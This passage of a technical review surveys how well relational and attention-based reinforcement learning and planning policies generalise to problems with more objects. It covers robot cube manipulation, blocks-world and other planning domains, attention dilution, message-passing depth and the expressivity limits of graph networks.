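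The zero-shot tests began where the curriculum ended:

- An agent that had learned to build a tower of N blocks could usually build one of N + 1, but success dropped sharply with two or more extra blocks. Li and colleagues suggest that a taller tower is harder to keep steady.
- When the blocks had to form two or three separate towers, the agent coped with up to two extra blocks. It had never practised this arrangement, but the towers were lower.
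- In pyramids, some blocks rest on two others. An agent trained on towers of up to four blocks built five- and six-block pyramids better than one trained on towers of up to six. Longer practice with vertical towers may have made the second agent less able to place a block off-centre.

In the last result, a curriculum that added more objects helped with the trained arrangement but could make a different arrangement with the same number of objects harder.

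### One cube among many

A simpler way to increase the number of objects is to add ones that the agent can ignore. Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, trained a simulated robot with three fingers to push or lift one cube to a target while two other cubes lay nearby. They then tested it with zero to nine other cubes.

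One robot manipulation experiment compared three networks that received the same exact information about cubes, fingers and the goal. One used attention, another was a relation network that examined every pair of objects, and the third examined only pairs that included the goal. The third is called a linear relation network because its computation grows in proportion to the number of objects. With nine cubes, it evaluates 12 pairs, compared with 169 for the full relation network.

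Both relation networks performed about as well with nine distractors as with two. The attention agent got steadily worse and failed completely with more than two added cubes. It also got worse when the researchers removed cubes, although that should have made the task easier.

The attention agent had learned the training task less reliably, but lack of tuning is an unlikely reason. Mambelli and colleagues tried more than 550 configurations and found no meaningful improvement. They varied the learning algorithm, the number of attention heads and the sizes of the vectors, but not how the objects' vectors were combined. The linear network also had a built-in hint that relations to the goal matter most. The full relation network had no such hint and still generalised, so the hint can't explain the whole difference.

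The full relation network generalised to every tested number of cubes only after training with at least three, while the linear one needed just two. Mambelli and colleagues had expected three to be necessary because a cube can get stuck between two others, which happens often in a crowded arena.

Small design choices had large effects. All three networks added up their vectors and then applied layer normalisation, which rescales the total so that its entries have a fixed average and spread. When the researchers replaced this step in the linear network with a simple average, the agent still learned the task but got worse as they added cubes. Making the final vector four times as long improved the training score slightly but reduced success with nine distractors by about 20%.

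Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) had encountered the same difficulty with sums in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*. Their agent moved around a two-dimensional world and followed goals in English, such as "grasp red cat". Its policy was a Deep Sets network, which chose each action from a sum over the objects. After training with three objects, the agent kept a reasonable success rate on familiar goals with up to ten objects. On goals it had never practised, its success rate dropped quickly as the number of objects rose. The researchers point out that the sum changes with every added object, and suggest varying the number of objects during training.

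Two baseline networks that read all the objects as one list did worse with three objects, on both familiar and new goals, across ten training runs. These networks can't accept a fourth object, so the test with more objects had no baseline.

### Pushing cubes seen through cameras

Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, gave their robot only camera images, whereas the robots above received exact positions from the simulator. The robot had to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. A separately trained image model turned each image into a set of vectors called particles, each describing a small region. An attention network then used these particles to choose the robot's movements.

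*EC-Diffuser* (2024) uses the same kind of particles but learns by imitating demonstrations. Its network generates a plan of future actions and particles by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The strongest baseline works the same way but generates only actions.

All three agents in the following table trained with three cubes. The first column of results gives the share of episodes in which every cube reached its target, and the other columns give the share of cubes that reached their targets.

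| Cubes | Reinforcement learning, all cubes placed | Reinforcement learning, share of cubes | EC-Diffuser, share of cubes | EC-Diffuser's best baseline, share of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 3 (training) | 84% | 94% | 89% | 39% |
| 4 | 72% | 91% | 86% | 21% |
| 5 | 57% | 88% | 77% | 16% |
| 6 | 40% | 83% | 71% | 12% |

The results look very different depending on how success is measured. With six cubes, the reinforcement learning agent placed 83% of them but finished the whole task only 40% of the time. Part of the drop in whole-task success comes from having more cubes to place. If each cube had kept its 94% chance of success, independently of the others, the agent would have placed all six in about 70% of episodes. That accounts for about a third of the fall from 84% to 40%, and the rest reflects worse performance on each cube.

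EC-Diffuser's baseline used the same particles, but it placed only 39% of the cubes when there were three, the number it was trained on. Its 12% with six cubes therefore comes from an agent that had not learned to place three reliably. In a harder task, which required turning T-shaped blocks to a given angle, EC-Diffuser's average error rose from 0.82 radians with three blocks to 0.95 with four, while the baselines did no better than chance even with three.

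As in Mambelli and colleagues' experiments, training with one or two cubes gave much poorer results. An agent trained with one cube never has to deal with another cube in its way. Haramati and colleagues measured how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its target. Adding one cube increased this distance about fifteenfold for an agent trained with one cube and nearly fourfold for an agent trained with two, but only by half for an agent trained with three.

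They tested this by putting the three targets next to each other. They compared their agent with SMORL, an earlier method that works on one object's goal at a time. With exact positions as input, their agent succeeded in 96% of episodes and SMORL in 72%. The two had performed about equally well with two cubes at random positions, so the gap comes mostly from handling several cubes together.

Haramati and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast errors grow. Suppose the true Q-function has the form of an attention network that averages over objects. Suppose also that, for up to M objects, the agent's Q-values are within ε of the truth and its attention weights within δ. Then with k more objects, the error in the Q-values is at most

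3ε + δ (3(M + k) + 2) / (1 − γ)

The bound grows linearly with k, and the agent's average return did fall at a roughly steady rate as the researchers added cubes. However, the theorem covers only k up to M − 1, so an agent trained with three cubes has a guarantee for at most five. The bound is also loose. With γ at 0.9 and five cubes, the second term is 170δ, while the Q-values can't exceed 10.

In the paper's most striking demonstration, the agent sorts twelve cubes by colour, but the paper gives no success rate. Even the six-cube result isn't zero-shot for the whole system, because the image model had already been trained on pictures of six cubes.

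Tasks with more objects usually take more steps, and an agent's value estimates become less reliable as the goal gets further away. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second network that proposes intermediate goals. The method generates several candidates, discards those that the value function rates as out of reach, and gives the robot the one nearest to the final goal. The proposals tend to move only a few objects at a time. With this addition, the robot succeeded more than two and a half times as often on the hardest task. The paper also reports generalisation to more objects, although the tests in this line of work use at most six objects, or four for stacking.

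### Why attention failed in one test and not in others

Agents with attention still worked on longer paths in Box-World, with an extra block in Li and colleagues' towers, and with three extra cubes in the camera experiments. In Mambelli and colleagues' task, attention failed completely with more than two extra cubes, while relation networks still worked with seven. The tasks differ in whether adding objects increased the number of vectors that attention had to process.

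| Task | Inputs to attention | Objects in training | Result with larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-World | One per image cell, always the same number | Varied | Over 88% on longer paths |
| Block stacking | One per block | One, then gradually more | Good with one extra block in a tower, then a sharp drop |
| Pushing cubes from images | A fixed number of particles per image | Always three cubes | Gradual decline up to six cubes |
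| One cube among distractors | One per cube and finger, and one for the goal | Always three cubes | Complete failure with more than two extra cubes |

In Box-World and the camera experiments, extra objects changed the contents of some vectors but not the number of vectors. In block stacking, the number of vectors changed, but the agent had trained with several different numbers of them. The attention agent that failed had trained only with seven vectors, one for each of the three cubes, the three fingers and the goal, but it received 14 when there were ten cubes.

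How the networks combine their vectors also matters. The Box-World agent took a maximum, which an irrelevant object often leaves unchanged, while Mambelli and colleagues used a sum in both their attention and relation networks. In a relation network, each term in the sum depends on only one pair of objects, and the linear version learned to give small values to pairs with distractors. Attention mixes all the objects before the sum, so one new cube can alter every term. In the researchers' plots, the final vectors from attention shifted as the number of cubes changed, while those from the relation networks stayed in the same region.

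This explanation fits all four results, but none of the studies changed these conditions one at a time. A direct test would train the attention agent from the distractor task with varying numbers of objects. Mambelli and colleagues kept the number fixed because varying it may be impractical with a real robot that has to reset its workspace after every attempt.

### Up to thirty cubes

The system that Mattes and colleagues tested in 2026 with up to thirty cubes avoids the problem by reducing the task to moving one cube at a time. It starts with a skill that can move a single cube and keeps that skill's weights fixed. One new network selects the next cube, and the skill receives a scene containing only that cube. A second new network uses the surroundings to adjust the skill's inputs and outputs, for example to steer around a stack or to release a cube on top of another.

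The second network gives each neighbouring cube a set of scores and keeps the lowest value of each score across all the neighbours. A neighbour five centimetres away gets the same scores in a scene of three cubes as in a scene of thirty. The researchers chose the minimum because the nearest obstacle is the one the robot is most likely to hit.

They compared the system with ten alternatives. Further training of the original skill, learning from the same local view without the skill, and an attention network over all the cubes each broke down within the range of sizes used in training. The attention network broke down even when it had learned from the original skill's behaviour, so the skill's knowledge alone wasn't enough. All of these had the same training budget, which makes the comparison fair in one respect. However, some might have succeeded with longer training, and their failures are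 partly failures to learn.

The unadjusted skill completed no episodes with three cubes, even with a hand-written order in which each cube's target was available when its turn came. The adjustments to the skill's movements were therefore essential. The approach also requires a known target position for every cube.

Learning to manipulate a few objects remains difficult even when their number is fixed. Mattes and colleagues cite a benchmark in which researchers train a separate policy for each number of cubes. Its best published baseline stacked two cubes in 23% of episodes and never completed the task with three or four.

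## How far do learned policies scale in planning problems?

In classical planning problems, the state is a list of true atoms, each action has a known and certain effect, and a person has already defined the objects and relations. This rules out causes of failure such as a slipping cube or a vision error, which can stop a robot from building a tower. If coverage drops on larger instances, the cause must be the policy or the limits on time and moves.

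Generator programs can produce new instances of almost any size, so researchers can enlarge a test one object at a time. They can then compare learned policies with planners. On small instances, an optimal planner finds the shortest plan. On large ones, a faster planner shows how many problems can be solved in the same time without learning.

### Early results

Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Action Schema Networks*, built a network directly from a domain's action descriptions. For the blocks world, it would have one module for each possible action, such as move(a,b), and one for each ground atom, such as clear(b). Layers of action modules alternate with layers of atom modules, and each action module connects only to the modules for related atoms. *ASNets* (2019), a longer paper on the same design, explains that the first and last layers both consist of action modules, so the network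 has an output for every action. All modules for the same type of action share weights.

Toyer and colleagues trained a network on small problems, using a mixture of exploration and supervised examples. On larger problems in several difficult domains, it significantly outperformed planners that don't learn.

*Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports results for agents that learned from reward on blocks-world problems with five blocks, where the goal could be any arrangement. The best of eight agents solved 98% of problems with ten blocks, 78% with twenty and 54% with thirty. Training directly on ten blocks failed, so training on five worked better even for solving the larger problems.

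Some of the failures with thirty blocks may be due to the limit of 100 moves. An agent can always put every block on the table and then build the goal, which takes at most 8 moves with five blocks but up to 58 with thirty. The limit therefore allows far fewer wasted moves in the larger problems.

The same paper also reports results in two other domains. In Sokoban, an agent trained on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes solved 89% of 15 by 15 levels with five. In a network of computers that crash at random, an agent trained with ten machines did almost as well with 160 as agents trained with 160. Rebooting whatever is down is already a strong policy in this domain, which makes the sixteenfold increase less impressive. In the blocks world, where the order of moves matters, the agent lost almost half its coverage over a sixfold increase.

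Karia and Srivastava used the same computer network task in 2022. They trained on three, four and six machines and tested on up to 50. Six machines have 64 possible states, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. They also trained on grids of up to 4 by 4 cells in a firefighting task and in the Game of Life, and on a task about choosing university courses. Without further learning, their agent clearly beat another method for learning relational Q-functions in three of the four domains. On most problems it also did about as well as a graph network given the exact probabilities of each action's effects.

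### Learning from optimal plans

In 2026, Müller and colleagues ran the most systematic scaling test so far, using supervised learning to train policies for ten planning domains. Their networks learn by imitating a planner, without rewards.

For each domain, the researchers generated up to 100 problems at every possible size from 2 to 100 objects. They gave an optimal planner 20 minutes and 64 GB of memory for each problem and kept the ones it solved. This limited the largest training problems to 16 objects in the blocks world, 18 in Floortile and 40 in Logistics.

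They trained state-value networks and Q-networks with each of the three graph encodings described earlier. The state-value networks score the states that the available moves lead to, and the faster Q-networks score the moves themselves.

### Why accurate Q-values led to random moves

As described earlier, plain training left the Q-networks with nearly equal values for all actions, so they often chose at random. To see why, suppose the goal is six moves away and the agent has three possible actions. The planner's example gives the number of moves to the goal for the chosen action, which is 6, but not for the other two. A network that predicts 6 for all three actions therefore has no error, even though it has learned only the distance to the goal and not which action leads there.

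State-value networks don't have this problem because the correct values fall as a plan proceeds, for example from 6 to 5 to 4. The network therefore has to learn what distinguishes states closer to the goal.

The penalty that Müller and colleagues added to the training error has the form

penalty = Σ max(0, B − Q(s,a)), summing over the actions the planner did not choose

B is the lowest cost the network may predict for an unchosen action without a penalty. In the simpler version described earlier, B is the optimal cost plus 1. In the example B is 7, so predicting 6 for both unchosen actions adds a penalty of 2. Raising both predictions to at least 7 removes the penalty.

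This can underrate an unchosen action, because a state may have several equally good actions. The policy can still be optimal, since the planner's action is also one of the best.

In the second version, B also depends on the state each action leads to. A heuristic that never overestimates the number of moves left gives a lower limit on the distance from that state to the goal. If the limit is nine moves, for example, the action's B is 10. If the heuristic shows that the goal has become unreachable, B is over 1,000. This version gave a higher B than the simple one for 17% of the unchosen actions.

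### The scaling test

Müller and colleagues measured how far the policies scale by running each one on randomly generated problems and increasing the number of objects until the policy solved fewer than 30% of the problems. They tested up to 100 objects, or up to 1,000 in Visitall, where the agent has to visit the cells of a grid. On a problem with n objects, a policy could make at most 100 + n moves and could not return to a state it had already visited. There was no time limit.

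The table gives the largest size reached by relational graph neural networks (R-GNNs), which pass messages directly over atoms. The last column is for the penalty that uses the heuristic.

| Domain | Largest training size | Plain Q-values | State values | Q-values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 16 | 5 | 52 | 55 |
| Floortile | 18 | 8 | 8 | 62 |
| Childsnack | 38 | 16 | 71 | 100 |
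| Ferry | 25 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Gripper | 25 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistics | 40 | 50 | 47 | 100 |
| Rovers | 26 | 36 | 53 | 100 |
| Satellite | 31 | 37 | 50 | 100 |
| Transport | 38 | 46 | 72 | 100 |
| Visitall (cells) | 81 | 256 | 256 | 961 |

In the blocks world, Floortile and Childsnack, the plain Q-networks failed at sizes well within the training range. They had not learned the tasks, so their scores provide little evidence about generalisation to larger problems.

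In Floortile, robots paint a floor and can't drive over painted tiles, so painting in the wrong order can make the goal unreachable. The state-value network solved no Floortile problems, probably because optimal plans never pass through dead ends, so it had no examples of them. The penalty teaches the Q-network about every move the planner rejected. Even the simple version, which doesn't use the heuristic, reached size 60.

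With the penalty, the policies reached size 100, the largest size tested, in eight of the ten domains, so their limits there may be higher. But a policy can reach size 100 and still fail on many smaller problems, so Müller and colleagues also added up the coverage at each size. If the test included every size from the smallest in training, these totals imply average coverage of 100% in Childsnack and 98% in Transport, but only about 71% in Rovers and 72% in Satellite.

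The encoding also affected how far the policy scaled. With the same penalty and nodes only for objects, the policy reached size 46 in Rovers and 73 in Satellite. Adding nodes for atoms raised these to 61 and 90.

The researchers trained each type of network three times, using only the smaller problems, and kept the version that did best on new problems of increasing size. Larger problems may therefore have influenced which version they tested. Because of this selection, the scores describe a good training run rather than a typical one.

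### Comparison with a planner

Müller and colleagues also compared their R-GNN policies with LAMA-first on seven domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. LAMA-first is a version of the LAMA planner that stops at the first plan it finds. LAMA guides its search partly by landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every solution. Each method had one minute and 8 GB of memory per problem and ran on the same type of processor.

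| Domain | State values | Q-values with penalty | LAMA-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 47.8% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Childsnack | 5.6% | 54.4% | 35.2% |
| Ferry | 54.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Floortile | 0.0% | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Rovers | 24.4% | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Satellite | 32.2% | 66.7% | 85.6% |
| Transport | 24.4% | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Average | 27.0% | 59.7% | 54.9% |

The learned policy had a slightly higher average, but the results varied widely by domain. It did better in four domains and clearly worse in Rovers and Satellite, where its coverage had also been lower in the scaling test.

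Coverage was much lower on the competition problems than in the scaling test, even in Childsnack, where the policy had solved nearly every problem with up to 100 objects. The competition problems are particularly difficult, and the test that used them had a time limit. A policy can therefore look better on randomly generated problems than on problems chosen to be hard.

The one-minute limit may also affect the ranking, because a planner can use extra time to search more states. LAMA-first can start on a new domain without training, whereas each policy needed a set of optimal plans and its own training. That preparation makes sense only for someone with many problems to solve in the same domain.

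### Learning without example plans

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025, first published in 2023), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained the same kind of network without examples from a planner. They used a form of actor-critic learning, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses moves and another, the critic, estimates the remaining cost.

Suppose the critic estimates that a state is six moves from the goal, and the actor moves to a state with an estimate of four. Counting the move itself, the total is five, one less than expected, so the update makes that move more likely. A total above six would have made it less likely. The actor assigns probabilities to possible next states instead of actions because the set of actions changes with the objects.

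The researchers departed somewhat from ordinary trial and error by listing every reachable state of each small training problem and sampling single moves from random states. Training on longer sequences of moves gave worse results. To use the finished policy, an agent also has to know which state each action would lead to.

The table below shows how the policies did on larger problems when they always took the most probable move to an unvisited state. The results are for the version that considers every possible move in each training update.

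| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% |
| Gripper | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% |
| Elevator | Up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | Up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 100% |
| Visitall | Up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 100% |
| Reward (collecting items in a maze) | Up to 10 cells wide, 8 items | 15–25 cells wide, up to 23 items | 80% |
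| Spanner | Up to 4 nuts, 6 spanners | Up to 12 nuts, 24 spanners | 68% |
| Logistics | Smallest problems | Largest problems | 36% |

Each test set had only 14 to 30 problems, so one extra failure changes coverage by several percentage points. In a version of blocks world with several towers and up to twenty blocks, the policy solved all 26 problems. On the 16 that an optimal planner also solved, the policy used 450 moves in total and the planner used 448.

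Coverage, the share of problems solved, is less informative when a policy can make many unnecessary moves. These policies could make up to 10,000 moves, and another version solved 77% of the Logistics problems. But where the shortest plans were known, its plans were 77 times as long.

Ståhlberg and colleagues traced the Logistics failure to a limit of the network, which couldn't determine whether a vehicle carrying a package was already in the package's destination city. Fern and colleagues' rule language had failed in Logistics because it couldn't express the same concept. Adding a predicate that supplies this information raised coverage from 36% to 91%. Changing the objective from reaching the goal by the shortest route to reaching it without going round in circles then raised coverage to 100%, with plans about 11% longer than optimal.

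Müller and colleagues' policy reached 100 objects in Logistics without an extra predicate. It trained on larger problems and received the available actions as atoms. In the standard version of Logistics, a driving action has both the truck and the city as arguments, which may have given the network the missing connection, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

In Spanner, an agent collects spanners on its way down a corridor and needs one for each nut at the end. It can't go back for any it has missed. The policies failed when there were more nuts or spanners than in training, although the network can in principle recognise a hopeless state. Coverage rose to 100% when training used a table of exact state values instead of the critic's estimates. The researchers concluded that the original training had not included enough hopeless states, but exact tables are practical only for small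 training problems.

### Problems with random events

Nyberg and Johnson's graph network system *Vejde* (2025) handles domains where actions can have uncertain results. They used eight domains, including computer maintenance, traffic control and lifts, with ten instances each. They randomly split each domain's instances into training and test sets, and repeated this five times. The test instances were new to the agent but could be smaller than the training instances, so the results measure generalisation to unfamiliar instances more than to larger ones.

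Vejde was compared with an ordinary neural network, trained separately on every instance, including each test instance, and with Prost, a planner that runs thousands of simulations before each action. In the table, 0 means no better than acting at random or doing nothing, whichever is better, and 1 is the best result of any method compared. The last column shows Vejde's scores when it learned by imitating Prost. These come from a separate comparison, so small differences from the other columns mean little.

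| Domain | Vejde, from reward | Separate networks, from reward | Prost | Vejde, imitating Prost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill teaching | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Academic advising | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Computer maintenance | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Traffic control | 0.61 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Invasive plants | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Crossing traffic | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
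| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Lifts | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

A single Vejde policy did about as well on new instances as the separate networks trained on those instances. It scored 0.05 higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the separate networks often scored poorly, and Prost scored 0.43 higher than Vejde on average.

On lift problems, Vejde did no better than a trivial policy when it learned from reward, but the same network scored 0.87 on new instances when it imitated Prost. So the network could represent a good general policy, but reward learning did not find it. With imitation, average scores on training and test instances differed by only 0.01.

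Imitation has its own weaknesses. In academic advising, Prost often did little better than doing nothing, and the network that copied it scored far below the one that learned from reward. In navigation, Prost usually reached the goal early and then did nothing for the rest of the episode, so many training examples showed an agent standing still. The results improved when Nyberg and Johnson removed these examples.

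Prost has the practical disadvantage of needing an accurate simulator every time it acts. Evaluating it took about two days, compared with minutes for the trained networks.

### Explicit rules from a few plans

None of these networks comes with a proof that it will eventually stop, let alone reach the goal. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, learn readable rules that are certain to stop, whatever the number of objects. For the goal of clearing one block, let n be the number of blocks above it. Two rules are enough:

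- If the hand is empty and n is above 0, pick up a block in a way that reduces n.
- If the hand is holding a block, put it down without changing n.

Neither rule increases n, and the agent can't pick up two blocks in a row. With ten blocks above the target, the policy therefore stops after ten pick-ups and ten put-downs. If the second rule allowed n to change, the agent could pick up the same block and put it back forever.

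The learning program accepts a set of rules only if it can construct this kind of argument for them. It ranks the features used in the rules. A feature at the lowest rank may change in only one direction. Each higher feature may change in only one direction while some lower-ranked feature stays the same. In the example, n has the lowest rank, and the hand can only go from full to empty while n stays the same.

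To find the rules, the program first has a planner solve a training problem and treats each step of the plan as an example of a good move. It then looks for a small set of simple features that distinguish good moves from known bad ones and goal states from other states. It tests the resulting rules on the training problems. If they don't cover some state, the planner supplies another good move. If they lead to a dead end, the program marks the last move as bad, then learns the rules again.

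Bonet and Geffner tried 34 domains and found rules that solved every training problem in 20 of them. In 14 of these, the program learned the final rules from a plan for a single problem, sometimes with a few extra moves. For the blocks world, it trained on five problems with ten blocks and produced 24 rules in about three and a half hours. These rules solved all 30 test problems with 20 to 45 blocks, although a few states required a short search because no single move fitted the rules.

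The method failed in the other 14 domains. In 11, including Rovers, the program lacked a feature to describe some necessary move. In the other three, including Satellite, it ran out of time. Rovers and Satellite were relatively hard for Müller and colleagues' networks too. The method also failed on full Logistics, but solved versions with only one package or one truck.

The rules are guaranteed to stop, but to reach the goal they must also cover every state the agent meets and never lead to a dead end. The program checks this only on the training problems. In Childsnack, the rules solved every training problem but only 41.7% of larger ones, whereas Müller and colleagues' network solved nearly all of its randomly generated problems with up to 100 objects.

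Explicit rules have the advantage that a person can read them and try to prove that they always reach the goal, as with the two rules for clearing a block. This is harder when there are many rules. For a small version of Sokoban, the program needed 50 rules to solve eight training puzzles, and Bonet and Geffner describe the result as highly overfitted.

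## Why do relational networks often get worse as problems grow?

A relational network can run on an instance of any size, but most of the policies in the previous section solved fewer problems as the number of objects rose. Sometimes the cause is the training objective. When Müller and colleagues changed only that objective, the size their policy reached in the blocks world rose from 5 to 55. Even after good training, a network may fail to pick out one relevant object among many, pass information too short a distance, or fail to distinguish two states that need different actions. Some problems are too hard for any fixed network, and small training instances may leave out situations that matter in large ones.

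### Combining more vectors

Attention converts scores into weights that add up to 1. If the only relevant object scores 3 higher than each of the others, its weight among n objects is e³ / (e³ + n − 1), which falls as n grows. The last column shows the score difference needed to keep the weight at 0.91.

| Objects | Weight when the difference is 3 | Difference needed for a weight of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
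| 3 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.2 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable if scores stay within fixed limits, as they do in a trained Transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. If the highest and lowest scores among n objects differ by δ, no object's weight can exceed e^δ / n. In Gemma 2B, a small language model, the researchers measured an average δ of 5.69 on a file of about 4,000 tokens. With that δ, no single token can get more than about 7% of the weight.

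They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes it put nearly all its weight on the right item, but the weight spread to other items as the researchers kept doubling the set size.

One remedy is to divide the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before computing the weights. A temperature of 0.5 doubles a score difference of 3 to 6, which raises the relevant object's weight among 50 objects from 0.29 to 0.89. Veličković and colleagues adjust the temperature at test time, but describe this as an ad hoc fix. It fails when an irrelevant object has the highest score, which sometimes happens in larger sets.

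Other kinds of aggregation have different weaknesses. Suppose a network gives each misplaced block the value 1 and every other block 0:

| State | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 blocks misplaced | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 of 40 blocks misplaced | 10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30 of 40 blocks misplaced | 30 | 0.75 | 1 |

The sum preserves the count, but a network trained on four blocks has never processed a total of 10 or 30. The mean stays within the range seen in training, but it doesn't distinguish the first two states, and the second needs many more moves. The maximum shows only that at least one block is misplaced, which is enough for a policy that moves any misplaced block but not for a value function that estimates the number of moves left. The best choice therefore depends on what the network has to compute. Even small changes matter. Mambelli and colleagues' robot got worse with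 extra cubes after they replaced a rescaled sum with a mean.

### Passing information far enough

A network with L rounds of messages can carry information along at most L links. Suppose a network with three rounds is used to clear the block at the bottom of a tower. With three blocks above the target, the top block's vector can show that the target is underneath. With ten blocks above it, the top block gets the same vector as the top of any other tall tower, so the network can't identify which tower to unstack.

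Mao and colleagues tested this with two tasks: finding a route between cities and clearing a block. They trained on small problems and compared networks that always had three layers with networks whose depth increased with the number of objects, n.

| Task and measure | Layers | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route, success rate | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Finding a route, success rate | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
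| Clearing a block, average moves | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clearing a block, average moves | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Both networks always cleared the block, because putting random clear blocks on the table eventually works. Coverage alone would therefore not have shown the difference between them.

Adding layers raises this limit but does not remove it. Ståhlberg and colleagues used 30 rounds in their reinforcement learning experiments, so their network could not compute shortest paths longer than 30 steps. They attribute some of the failures in the Reward domain to this limit, because the nearest item was sometimes too far away for the agent to head towards it.

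Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, calculated how much a shallow network loses. In one example, every node in a ring holds an independent random number and has to output a scaled sum of all the numbers within m steps. A network with k rounds can use only 2k + 1 of these 2m + 1 numbers. If k is less than m, its mean squared error is therefore at least

1 − (2k + 1) / (2m + 1)

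where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing zero. With three rounds, the minimum error is 0 when m is 3, 0.67 when m is 10 and 0.93 when m is 50. More training can't reduce it, because the missing numbers never reach the node.

Some long computations need only a few rounds. In another of their examples, a node's influence shrinks by a factor of α with each step, so stopping after k rounds adds an error of at most α²ᵏ. With α = 0.5, the error is below 0.001 after five rounds, however large the graph is.

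When distant nodes do matter, a network that uses the same function in every round can run for more rounds. Wang and colleagues call this a looped GNN. But small errors can build up over the rounds. Suppose a network should count the blocks in a tower by adding 1 each round, but it has learned to add 1.05. After four rounds the total is 4.2, which still rounds to the right answer, but after 30 rounds it is 31.5 instead of 30.

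Wang and colleagues propose keeping the learned function fixed and training a small controller to adjust the vectors between rounds. They train the controller on labelled graphs of intermediate size and test the system on larger ones. They prove that the adjustment helps on average when the improvement it can make exceeds the error from learning it on limited data plus any benefit lost on larger graphs.

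Some tasks have stronger guarantees. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Nerem and colleagues on shortest paths. Under certain conditions, training with a penalty that favours sparse weights produces a network that carries out the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's distance using its neighbours' distances. Such a network works on graphs of any size.

A designer can also shorten the chain by adding the predicate "above", which lets the network find the block to remove in a fixed number of rounds.

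### Telling states apart

A network cannot distinguish some states however many rounds it runs, and a procedure called colour refinement shows which ones. It starts by giving every node the same colour, unless the nodes already have different features. Each round then gives two nodes the same colour only if they already shared one and their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. The procedure stops when a round creates no new distinctions.

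In both a pair of separate triangles and a single ring of six nodes, every node has exactly two neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same colour, colour refinement never separates them, so both graphs end with six nodes of one colour. Ordinary message passing can't make any distinction that colour refinement misses, so it produces the same output for both graphs, even with more weights or more training data.

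This limit corresponds to a logic called C₂, which has two variables and can count. C₂ can express "x has at least two neighbours", and it can reuse its variables to describe those neighbours' neighbours. It can't express "x, y and z are all connected to each other", because that requires keeping track of three objects at once.

Many planning problems involve relations of this kind. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, give the example of a key that opens a lock if both have the same shape:

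opens(k, l) = there is some s such that key(k, s) and lock(l, s)

The formula needs a third variable, s, to connect the key and the lock.

In Logistics, this limit can appear when the number of packages grows. Suppose two cities each have a depot and a shop, and each depot holds one package. In one state, each package must go to the shop in its own city, which requires a truck. In another, each must go to the shop in the other city, which requires a plane. Following the links from package to depot to city to shop and back to a package gives two loops of four objects in the first state and one loop of eight in the second. As with the triangles and the ring, message passing can't distinguish these states. This ambiguity doesn't arise with only one package, because if its city contains a package's destination, that destination must be its own.

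The experiments in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) matched this theory. The networks learned general optimal policies in domains where C₂ was enough to define the optimal value function, but not in domains that needed C₃, the same logic with three variables.

### More expressive networks

A network can reach the power of C₃ by keeping a vector for every triple of objects. But 50 objects would then need 125,000 vectors instead of 50, which Ståhlberg and colleagues considered infeasible. Their 2024 network, R-GNN[1], keeps a vector for every pair, or 2,500 for 50 objects. It adds triangles that let the pairs (a,b) and (b,c) send a message to (a,c), but only if a and b appear together in some atom, and so do b and c. The table shows coverage on 20 larger problems in each domain that needs C₃. "All triangles" is a version that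 includes every possible triangle.

| Domain | Ordinary R-GNN | Pairs without triangles | R-GNN[1] | All triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 45% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Logistics | 50% | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| Rovers | 45% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Vacuum (cleaning robots) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visitall with coordinates | 25% | 75% | 100% | 95% |

The ordinary network solved every Vacuum problem, but mostly by accident. Its plans averaged 215 moves, compared with 9 for R-GNN[1]. Each robot in this domain can use different routes, so the network has to work out which robot has the shortest one.

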